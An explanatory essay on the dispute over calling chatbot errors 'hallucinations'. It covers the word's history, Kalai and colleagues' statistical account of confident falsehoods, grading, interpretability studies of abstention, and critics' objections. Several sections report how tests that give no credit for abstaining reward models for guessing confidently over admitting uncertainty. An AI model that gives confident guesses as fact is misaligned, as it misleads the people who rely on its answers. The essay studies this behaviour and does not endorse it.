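# Are language model errors hallucinations or the output of an inexact tool?

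## What is a chatbot "hallucination", and what is the dispute about?

A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Their false statements are as fluent as their true ones, and readers often cannot tell the two apart. Researchers, companies and journalists commonly call these errors "hallucinations", but some computer scientists reject the name. Some of them also hold that a language model is an inexact tool, whose users should expect some wrong output and check for it.

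In September 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a post on its website called *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). It describes how researchers asked "a widely used chatbot" for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. The research paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), instead gives one wrong title from each of three chatbots. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005. Meta's model Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. The dissertation dates from 2001. All three titles are plausible for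 a computer scientist in Kalai's field, and nothing in their wording shows that they are wrong.

The paper also describes a trial in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### How one question gets several answers

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) defines a language model, in the broad sense, as a computer program for tasks whose input or output is sentences of natural language. Large language models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical settings adjusted during training. They process text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several. Given some text, the model calculates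 a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building the answer one token at a time.

The picking is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. Suppose a model gives three candidate dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the question is asked many times, all three dates will turn up in roughly those proportions. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At *T* = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5, the leading date rises from 50% to about 66%, and the least likely falls from 20% to about 11%. When *T* is close to zero, the leading date is picked practically every time.

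The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy showed the effect of temperature in a May 2015 blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. He had trained a small network on the investor Paul Graham's essays to predict single characters rather than tokens. At a very low temperature, it repeated the same phrase about startups over and over. Higher temperatures gave more variety and more mistakes.

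The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave are what one would expect if no date was much more probable than the others. Kalai and his co-authors mention that researchers use this kind of inconsistency as a warning sign. The sign is imperfect, because if the most probable date is wrong, a model run at a low temperature will give the same wrong date each time. To explain why a model gives a date at all when told to answer only if it knows, one has to look at how developers train and test these systems.

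### Kinds of error

The wrong dissertation titles are false about the world. An output can also be unfaithful to a source the user supplied, as when a summary of a contract includes a clause that the contract lacks. An output can have one failing without the other, since a summary can faithfully repeat a mistake in the original or add a correct fact that the original doesn't contain.

Researchers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for a similar division. Kalai and colleagues call an error intrinsic when it contradicts the user's prompt, and extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic error is miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The word is in the prompt and has one D, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and other companies' chatbots gave answers as high as 7.

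Developers often supply the source themselves through retrieval. The system searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the model what it finds along with the question, and the model answers from that material. *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), from Facebook AI Research (Facebook is now Meta), describes an early chatbot of this kind. One network writes a search query from the conversation so far, the system adds the results to the conversation, and the model then generates its reply. In the company's own tests, the rate of hallucination fell from 9.1% in the previous version to 3.0%. Retrieval gives readers a source to check the answer against, but the model can misreport that source, which is an unfaithful error, and the source may itself be wrong. None of the chatbots that supplied Kalai's dissertation titles had searched the web.

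A model can also decline to answer, for example by producing "I don't know". This is abstention. The contrast is with a confident error, meaning an error that comes with no expression of doubt, and it is confident errors that OpenAI has in mind when it writes of hallucinations. The company's post compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
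|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranked by correct answers alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini. But it got three quarters of the questions wrong, compared with about one quarter for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini 24%.

Instead of answering flatly or abstaining, a model can give an answer and state how confident it is. Calibration is the match between that confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Calibration does not require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives every day of the year an equal chance of being Kalai's birthday is well calibrated but no help in finding the date. Likewise, a model that assigns equal probability to every possible text scores perfectly on the measure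 of calibration in Kalai and colleagues' mathematics. According to OpenAI's post, calibration may be easier for a small model than for a larger one. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how far its answer can be trusted.

### How the word changed its meaning

"Hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, which *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, translates as "to wander in the mind". In computing, the word first referred to something engineers wanted.

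The term seems to have first appeared in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986), which set out to design a network that would clean up images of fingerprints. Fingerprint examiners match prints by their branch points and ridge endings, and about twelve of these are enough to establish a match. But sweat pores leave holes in the ridges, and smudges form bridges between them, so an image contains many more branch points and endings than the finger does. Mjolsness approached the problem in two stages. The first, which he called "hallucination", was to obtain a network that turned random input into clean patterns resembling fingerprints. The second was to modify the network so that a real, noisy print produced a clean pattern close to it. A network that hallucinated well had what he called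 the right "vocabulary" of outputs before it processed a real print.

Baker and Kanade (1999) next applied the word to faces. *Hallucinating Faces*, their technical report from Carnegie Mellon University, presented a method for enlarging small pictures of faces, such as those from surveillance cameras. For each part of the small picture, the program searched its training photographs for the one that most resembled that part at low resolution, and used that photograph's fine detail to predict what was missing. The program could enlarge a face from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". In the conference version, Baker and Kanade (2000) reported that, with enough training images, the method did better than a standard way of enlarging pictures on almost every face. It did worse than the standard method on a set of miscellaneous pictures,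 mostly of outdoor scenes.

They also made a remark that fits chatbots rather well. The enlargement adds no new information about the person in the picture, but they expected it to make viewers much more confident about whether they had met that person.

Later accounts of this history differ in places from the original works. In *Just noise in the neurons*, an essay against the word "hallucination", Chris von Csefalvay (2025) says that, as far as he can tell, the term came from Baker and Kanade, but the fingerprint thesis is thirteen years older than their first report. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) also places the origin in computer vision, but describes the early hallucinations there as distorted or fabricated elements in generated images. In the fingerprint and face papers, the word instead refers to the method and its intended result.

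The unfavourable sense developed in language research. Machine translation researchers described hallucination as a failure as early as the 2000s, and by the late 2010s researchers at Google were using the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. The meaning probably changed because a translator's client wants nothing added to the source, whereas an engineer who enlarges a blurred face wants the program to add detail that the input lacks.

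Karpathy's 2015 blog post falls somewhere in between. He trained a network on the text of Wikipedia and had it generate new articles, one of which contained a Yahoo web address. He told his readers, with some amusement, that the address didn't exist and that "the model just hallucinated it". The false address was unwanted, though nobody was relying on the network to produce a real one. He used the word again in the caption to a page of meaningless generated algebraic geometry, laid out like a real textbook.

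By 2019 "hallucination" was a technical term for a fault. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) collects definitions from the research literature, and those from 2019 and 2020 mostly concern fluent text that is unfaithful to its source or goes beyond it. The term broadened when it was applied to chatbots, because a person chatting with one usually supplies no source. When Facebook released its first Blender chatbot in 2020, the Canadian writer Stephen Downes recorded the commentator Jesse Lehrich's reaction that the bot was prone to lying and that Facebook called this "hallucinating knowledge". In July 2021 Facebook AI Research applied the phrase to both that chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-3, and explained it as confidently stating incorrect information, a definition based on truth about the world rather than faithfulness to a source.

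In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, a reader commented under *Eliza reborn?* (2022), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, that "hallucination" was already "entrenched as the standard term of art". The reader added that the same behaviour in humans is called confabulation. Newspapers took up the word in 2023, and that year the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense to its entry and chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year. The constructive sense survives in some sciences. Protein designers, for instance, speak of hallucinating molecules that do not occur in nature.

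### Two questions in one dispute

The dispute mixes the question of what to call the errors with the question of how to use a system that makes them.

Critics of the term "hallucination" include the software engineer Mary Shaw and the data scientist Usama Fayyad, who object that it makes a program sound like a person. Von Csefalvay argues that a language model has no senses to deceive it and that its false statements are just wrong.

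Those who keep the word "hallucination" treat it as an established technical term that need not imply a mind. Kalai and colleagues use it throughout, but note that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) also keeps the word, but acknowledges that experts such as Christopher Manning and Gary Marcus would prefer a different one.

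In the practical dispute, one side regards the errors as a defect that developers can and should reduce. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. It also says the main tests of language models should penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty.

The other side, which includes Shaw and Fayyad, regards a language model as an inexact tool. In their view, some of its output will be wrong, so people should use it for tasks where some errors are acceptable and check the output before relying on it.

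A person's view of the word "hallucination" does not determine how they think the errors should be handled. OpenAI's researchers keep the word but trace hallucinations to ordinary statistical error. Von Csefalvay rejects the word and considers false outputs a necessary feature of a program that works by probability. Someone could just as consistently reject the word and demand that developers eliminate the errors, or keep it and check every answer.

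## How does a language model come to state a falsehood with confidence?

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. During pretraining, software adjusts the model's numerical settings until its predictions fit a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. During post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors originate in pretraining and persist through post-training because of how developers grade their models.

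### Pretraining

Pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent writing to imitate. Labels would help, but they would not remove every error. In an example from OpenAI's post, a program trained on millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell the two apart reliably. If each label instead gave the pet's birthday, the program would keep making mistakes however advanced it was, because nothing in a photograph reveals the date. Large language models rarely get spelling or matching brackets wrong because these follow patterns, which birthdays do not.

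The confident tone comes from the text the model imitates. Obituaries and encyclopaedias state dates of birth without hedging, so the model does too. It may spread its probability thinly over dozens of dates, but each answer states just one, unhedged, and someone who reads a single answer cannot see the spread.

To show that errors follow even from error-free training text, Kalai and colleagues compare the task of writing valid text with the task of recognising it. Any language model can do the second task in a rough way, because it assigns a probability to every text. The researchers set a threshold and treat the model as classifying a text as valid if its probability lies above the threshold. They then prove that a model which classifies badly must also write badly. The proof uses these quantities:

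- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each set.
- *G* is the generative error rate, meaning the probability that a text the model writes belongs to *E*.
- *C* is the misclassification rate on an imaginary test. Half of the test consists of valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked at random from *E*. The model classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|.
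- *δ* (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts that lie above the threshold and how often those same texts occur in the training distribution.

The result is

*G* ≥ 2*C* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The factor of two appears in both kinds of classification error. Suppose the model gives some false text a probability above 1/|*E*| and so classifies it as valid. That text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears there. Now suppose the model gives some valid texts a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and so classifies them as errors, and that these texts make up 40% of the training distribution and therefore 20% of the test. A well-calibrated model also writes texts with such low probabilities about 40% of the time. The valid ones can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, which is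 small, so the rest of that 40% must be errors. In both cases the rate of errors in writing is at least twice the rate of errors in classification, less the two small terms.

The bound can be very tight, as in the case of one person's birthday. If we ignore the answer "I don't know" for now, one date is valid and 364 are errors. When the training text never mentions the birthday, a model with no other information about it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so *C* is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the error rate of a random guess.

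The argument depends on *δ* being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which rises when the model gives real text a low probability. If *δ* were large, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by the same factor would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached its minimum. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning during post-training made the calibration worse.

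According to Kalai and colleagues, any program that closely fits the distribution of its training text will make errors of this kind, whatever its internal design. Their proof does not depend on language models producing one word at a time. Critics sometimes blame errors on this "autocomplete" design, in which a model begins a sentence such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has to finish it.

### Facts that appear only once

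For facts without a pattern, the researchers can estimate how many errors to expect by using a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a collection of text contains 100 mentions of people's birthdays, and 20 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's method, the chance that the next mention will concern someone new is about 20%. The number of people who appear once thus indicates how many do not appear at all, and the model can only guess those people's birthdays.

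Kalai and colleagues call the share of such one-off mentions the singleton rate, *s*. If *N* is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm, their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

*G* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million training examples, 18% for 100 million and 19% for 10 billion. So the usual summary of the result, that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear once, assumes a very large body of text. The researchers also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to *s*, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

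Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, which is consistent with the theorem because training text mentions capitals many times. Later experiments have largely confirmed the relationship between errors, singletons and calibration, according to the version of the work published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

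Bibliographic references fit this account less well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical article appears on web pages, in CVs and in other articles' reference lists, and the singleton rate should be low. But chatbots are notorious for inventing references. The researchers note that this does not contradict a lower bound, since errors can have other causes, and they suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. We therefore cannot predict how often a model will be wrong on a given subject from the singleton rate alone.

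A model can also be badly suited to a task. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because it does not use the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence. If the two pronouns are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK have a similar explanation. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Changing the system's design can fix this kind of error, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was missing from the training text.

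Real training text also contains falsehoods, which models copy, and users ask questions unlike anything in it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which misleads some models because it resembles a more common riddle. They expect such factors to raise error rates above the lower bounds they derived.

### Grading

Post-training can teach a model to produce "I don't know", and several methods have reduced errors. But in November 2025, ChatGPT expanded the abbreviation PGGB as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included "I don't know" or a request for context.

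Kalai and colleagues attribute confident falsehoods largely to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday averages 1/365 of a point. A guess therefore always has a higher expected score than an abstention, as in an exam without negative marking.

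A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.6 for the chance of being right and loses 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, for the chance of being wrong. The average is −0.6, so abstaining is better. In general, a guess made with probability *q* of being right, under a penalty of *L* points, has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*. This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

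| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Entrance exams in India deduct marks for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential language model tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an abstention could still score below a fair answer that contained an invented detail. The researchers doubt that a few more hallucination tests would change much while the main scoreboards reward guessing. They would rather change the scoring of the tests that developers already use and state the penalty for errors in each question. They call such a test an "open rubric", and it lets developers see whether a model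 abstains more often as the stated penalty rises.

In a test of the idea, four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced the number of wrong answers from every model, but it also lost some correct ones. GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, so it would rank higher on accuracy without the safeguard. When the question came with a stated penalty, all four models scored higher with the safeguard.

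All four were also overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, which were stated in the questions, each model without the safeguard scored below zero, worse than if it had abstained from every question.

The experiment shows which version of a model ranks higher on a scoreboard, but not how much of the error rate in actual products comes from scoreboards, or whether developers would build more cautious models if the scoring changed. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users seldom state a penalty or a confidence threshold, so a test without one may be closer to normal use. Their three categories of correct, wrong and abstained also leave out answers such as "I would guess", and do not reflect how serious an error is. Connecting a model to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

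### Inside the model

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, investigated what happens inside one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it produces an error. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called circuit tracing. The method breaks a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and maps how features strengthen or suppress one another.

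Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account for general readers, reports that Claude declines to answer by default, because a circuit that is active from the start leads it to say that it lacks the information. When a question concerns a familiar person or thing, "known entity" features suppress this circuit and Claude answers. For example, Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", a name it has no information about. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, Claude stated that Batkin plays chess.

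The same thing can happen without any intervention when a name is common enough in the training text to activate the "known entity" features but the model has learned little else about the person. The features then suppress the default refusal, and Claude produces a plausible answer. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, whose name Claude recognises, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write.

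The chess answer is good evidence that these features can cause an error, because it changed when the researchers changed the features. The researchers have only a hypothesis about how many everyday errors have this cause. Other researchers found similar recognition features in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and changed its behaviour by altering them, so the mechanism does not seem unique to Claude. They also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that help predict wrong answers.

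In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined why a model answers when it carries a signal that it should not. They studied ten models from five families, all small enough to examine in detail. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which they had withheld. They took the model's highest score for a first token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know". If this margin was zero or above, they counted the model as preferring to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

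The margin partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was picked at random, the margin was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and tests, compared with 50% by chance. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin still favoured answering.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produced the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and observed which gates stayed open or closed under pressure to do the opposite. About 5% of the components in a typical model mattered. Those in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and those in later layers counteracted this, often too weakly to change the outcome. Amplifying the components that favour abstention, even to a thousand times their normal strength, hardly reduced the number of unjustified answers.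 A small separate program trained on the activity of all these components worked better, raising the accuracy of the choice between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points and cutting needless abstentions to well under half their previous number.

The researchers conclude that such errors are failures of control, not of knowledge. Their evidence supports this for questions that have no answer, or none in the material supplied. But the question of Kalai's birthday does have an answer, and a model can get it wrong with no sign in the model that anything is wrong. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) come closer to a general predictor in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*. They measured how coherently a model's internal processing tracked context and found much higher error rates where coherence was low, with a correlation of −0.86. A correlation of that size could help detect errors,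 but it does not by itself show that incoherence causes them.

### Are the errors inevitable?

If a model's internal signals were perfect, it could answer every question it would get right and decline the rest. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that no language model used as a general problem solver can be free of errors. The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

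A table could have a row for each language model at every stage of its training and a column for each possible question, with the models' answers in the cells. We can define the "right" answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as anything other than the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. We can make every model wrong about infinitely many by requiring the right answer to the hundredth question to differ from the answers of all the first hundred models, and likewise for every other question. The argument works for any model design and any amount of training data.

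Xu and colleagues, however, choose the right answers after seeing what the models produce. Their proof shows that, for some set of right answers, every model in the table makes errors, but it gives no reason to think anyone wants those answers. They also offer more practical examples, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. At 20 characters the list has more than a million entries, and it doubles with each further character, so it soon needs more computing time than any existing model has. They note that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's ability, which would include most questions about birthdays and dissertations. They also note that the main theorem does not apply to a model that consults a search engine or database, because the model then receives information beyond its training examples.

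Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang make the most direct published criticism in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the theorem, and strengthen it, but deny that it explains any practical problem. Infinitely many questions can have a very small total probability. If half of all questions were one word long, a quarter two words, an eighth three words and so on, there would be infinitely many questions of more than 20 words, but only about one in a million questions asked would be that long. They also prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of an error can be made as close to zero as one likes. If a model makes errors often enough to matter, they argue, the cause is its data or its algorithm.

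The proof by Suzuki and his co-authors is no more practical. It relies on a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer and outputs a blank for anything else. The proof assumes that the training answers are all acceptable and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. The data the program needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, you can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki's team acknowledges that the amount of data can be huge, and says they mean only to rebut the practical conclusions people draw from diagonalisation.

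Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that errors are inevitable by describing a program that makes none. It has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound on the error rate does not rule out this program, because the program is badly calibrated. If the training text always gives a date and the program always abstains, *δ*, the bound's measure of miscalibration, is at its maximum and the bound does not guarantee any errors. They therefore conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which pretraining keeps calibrated.

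The two sides disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Xu and colleagues also write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict their claim to "useful" models that eventually answer something outside their training data. A model made of stored answers and a calculator would be of little use as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore proves that a model without errors can exist, but not that such a model could be as widely useful as people expect ChatGPT to be.

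Other researchers question how well abstention works. Nguyen and colleagues cite large-scale evaluations in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning dependably solved the problem. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the cases that keep arising in the world that the training data did not cover. The bound on one-off facts assumes that the questions a model is asked come from the same distribution as its training examples, so it does not measure this risk.

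### What the causes mean for the dispute

A base model produces a true date of birth and a false one by the same calculation, and nothing marks the false one as a malfunction. This supports the critics who call false outputs ordinary errors rather than hallucinations. Von Csefalvay also claims that any program that works by probability must produce some false outputs. That is true of a calibrated base model with gaps in its knowledge, but not of every system developers can build from one, because a system can use the model's probabilities to decide when not to answer.

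The inexact-tool view also has to account for differences between errors. Spelling out a word corrects a miscount of its letters, and a search can supply a date that the training text lacked. When a model answers wrongly because a name is half familiar, or because its developers rewarded guessing, developers could reduce such errors without giving the model any new knowledge. The model would also give fewer correct answers, as the trial on SimpleQA showed, and how many are worth losing depends on how much an error would harm the person who relies on the answer.

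## What do critics object to in the word "hallucination", and does the wording matter?

Critics object that "hallucination" describes a failure of human perception, suggests that the program has a mind, makes errors sound like oddities, and borrows a symptom of illness. Some also think the word helps companies avoid blame when an error harms someone. Argument can settle the part of this dispute that is about what the word means, but claims about how it affects readers need evidence.

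### A program without senses

A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater give the example of Macbeth, whose normally reliable eyesight fails him when he sees a dagger floating in the air. They argue that nothing comparable fails in ChatGPT, because the program never tries to represent the world. It produces text that resembles human writing, and does so in the same way whether the text is true or false. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, makes a similar argument in the university's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025). He writes that to hallucinate is to break from reality, and that a language model does not perceive reality in the first place.

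The critics are right about perception, at least for a model that processes only text. Kalai and colleagues concede this, though they still use the word "hallucination". It fits a little better when a model describes a photograph and mentions an object that is not in it.

It is fair to say that nothing fails when a base model produces a falsehood, but this is less clear for a chatbot. When a half-familiar name wrongly switches off Claude's default refusal, a mechanism that usually works has failed, although the failure has nothing to do with the senses. The default refusal also counts against Marwala's claim that these systems have no inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know".

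### What the word suggests about the machine

Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, argues in the university's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?* (2023) that people who use the word "hallucination" credit the model with intent, consciousness, rational behavior by default and some form of understanding. He would rather say that "the model made an error".

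Intent is the weakest item on Fayyad's list, because people do not hallucinate on purpose. A speaker who wanted to suggest a purpose would say that the chatbot lied. His objection about consciousness is stronger, because people experience their hallucinations. His objection about understanding depends on whether language models lack it, and researchers disagree about that.

The objection that matters most in practice is that "hallucination" implies a model is rational by default. A hallucination is a departure from a person's normal perception, so a reader who hears that a chatbot "sometimes hallucinates" may assume that the rest of its output is sound. That assumption is badly wrong for some tasks, as o4-mini's results on SimpleQA showed.

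Fayyad's replacement would not satisfy the strictest critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie, who argue that so-called AI does not make "mistakes" either. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they trace their complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he warned researchers against naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" before they had shown that it understood anything. He suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and then see whether they could convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

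Part of the problem is making the model the subject of the sentence. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that a verb such as "says" invites readers to treat its subject as someone who means something, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". "ChatGPT hallucinated" has the same structure, and so does "ChatGPT made an error". Bender and Inie would therefore rewrite the whole sentence around the people who use the system and what they use it for. They prefer to ask what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at".

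They admit that such phrasing can feel awkward. It can also be less precise. Bender and Inie have since proposed "undesirable output" as an alternative to "hallucination", but that term would also cover an insult or a recipe for poison. Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot gets facts wrong needs a narrower term. "Error" is narrower and doesn't imply that the model experiences anything, even when the model is the subject of the sentence.

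### Errors as quirks, and a symptom as a label

Mary Shaw objects that the word "hallucination" excuses bad results. She called it "appalling" in 2024 and again in a footnote to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), her July 2026 keynote to a software engineering conference. In her view, the word makes the software sound human and presents objectively incorrect results as idiosyncratic quirks of the system. The difference matters to an engineer because people tend to put up with quirks, but when a program returns the wrong result, someone should find out why and decide whether the program is good enough for its job.

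Marwala adds that the word makes an error sound like an uncontrollable glitch in an emerging consciousness, which distracts from causes such as incomplete training data. According to *Why "Hallucination"?* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu similarly argue that the comparison with human consciousness romanticises AI and blurs the line between existing systems and the general intelligence of science fiction.

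The best reply is that researchers who use the word, including Kalai and colleagues and the researchers at Anthropic, still look for specific causes of the errors. Using the term has evidently not led these specialists to think the errors are mysterious or unimportant. Shaw and Marwala could answer that they are concerned with customers and the public, who do not read the research.

Shaw's footnote ends by jokingly citing the health website WebMD's advice that anyone who has hallucinations should see a doctor. The word's medical meaning also leads to a separate objection. Annette Gerstenberg traced the term's history in a 2025 paper, and University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025) reports her view that using it for unfounded AI output is misleading and potentially stigmatising. People who hear voices as part of an illness may not want their symptom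 used as shorthand for making things up.

This objection concerns how people regard patients, so it would stand even if every reader understood exactly how chatbots work. A precise technical definition does not answer it either, since patients and their neighbours still hear the ordinary word. But the objection has not been backed by measurement. A survey could compare attitudes towards patients who hallucinate between people who had read about "hallucinating" chatbots and people who had read about chatbot errors. The objection also counts against replacing the word with "confabulation", which is the name of a symptom too.

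### Moving the blame

Hicks, Humphries and Slater give three reasons why the choice of word matters. Misleading terms give the public a false idea of the technology. They also encourage people to attribute human features to chatbots, as a Google employee did in coming to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. And if people treat a chatbot as an agent, they may blame it instead of the people who made or used it.

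Many other critics share this last concern. Förster and Skop argue that technology companies use the metaphor to deflect responsibility for false output. Marwala writes that it "lets developers and companies off the hook", and Bender and Inie say that describing the systems in human terms hides the actions of the people who build and use them. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that such language lets large companies control the debate about regulation, and that generative AI systems are "products—not people". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* recommends more operational language in policy and procurement for the same reason.

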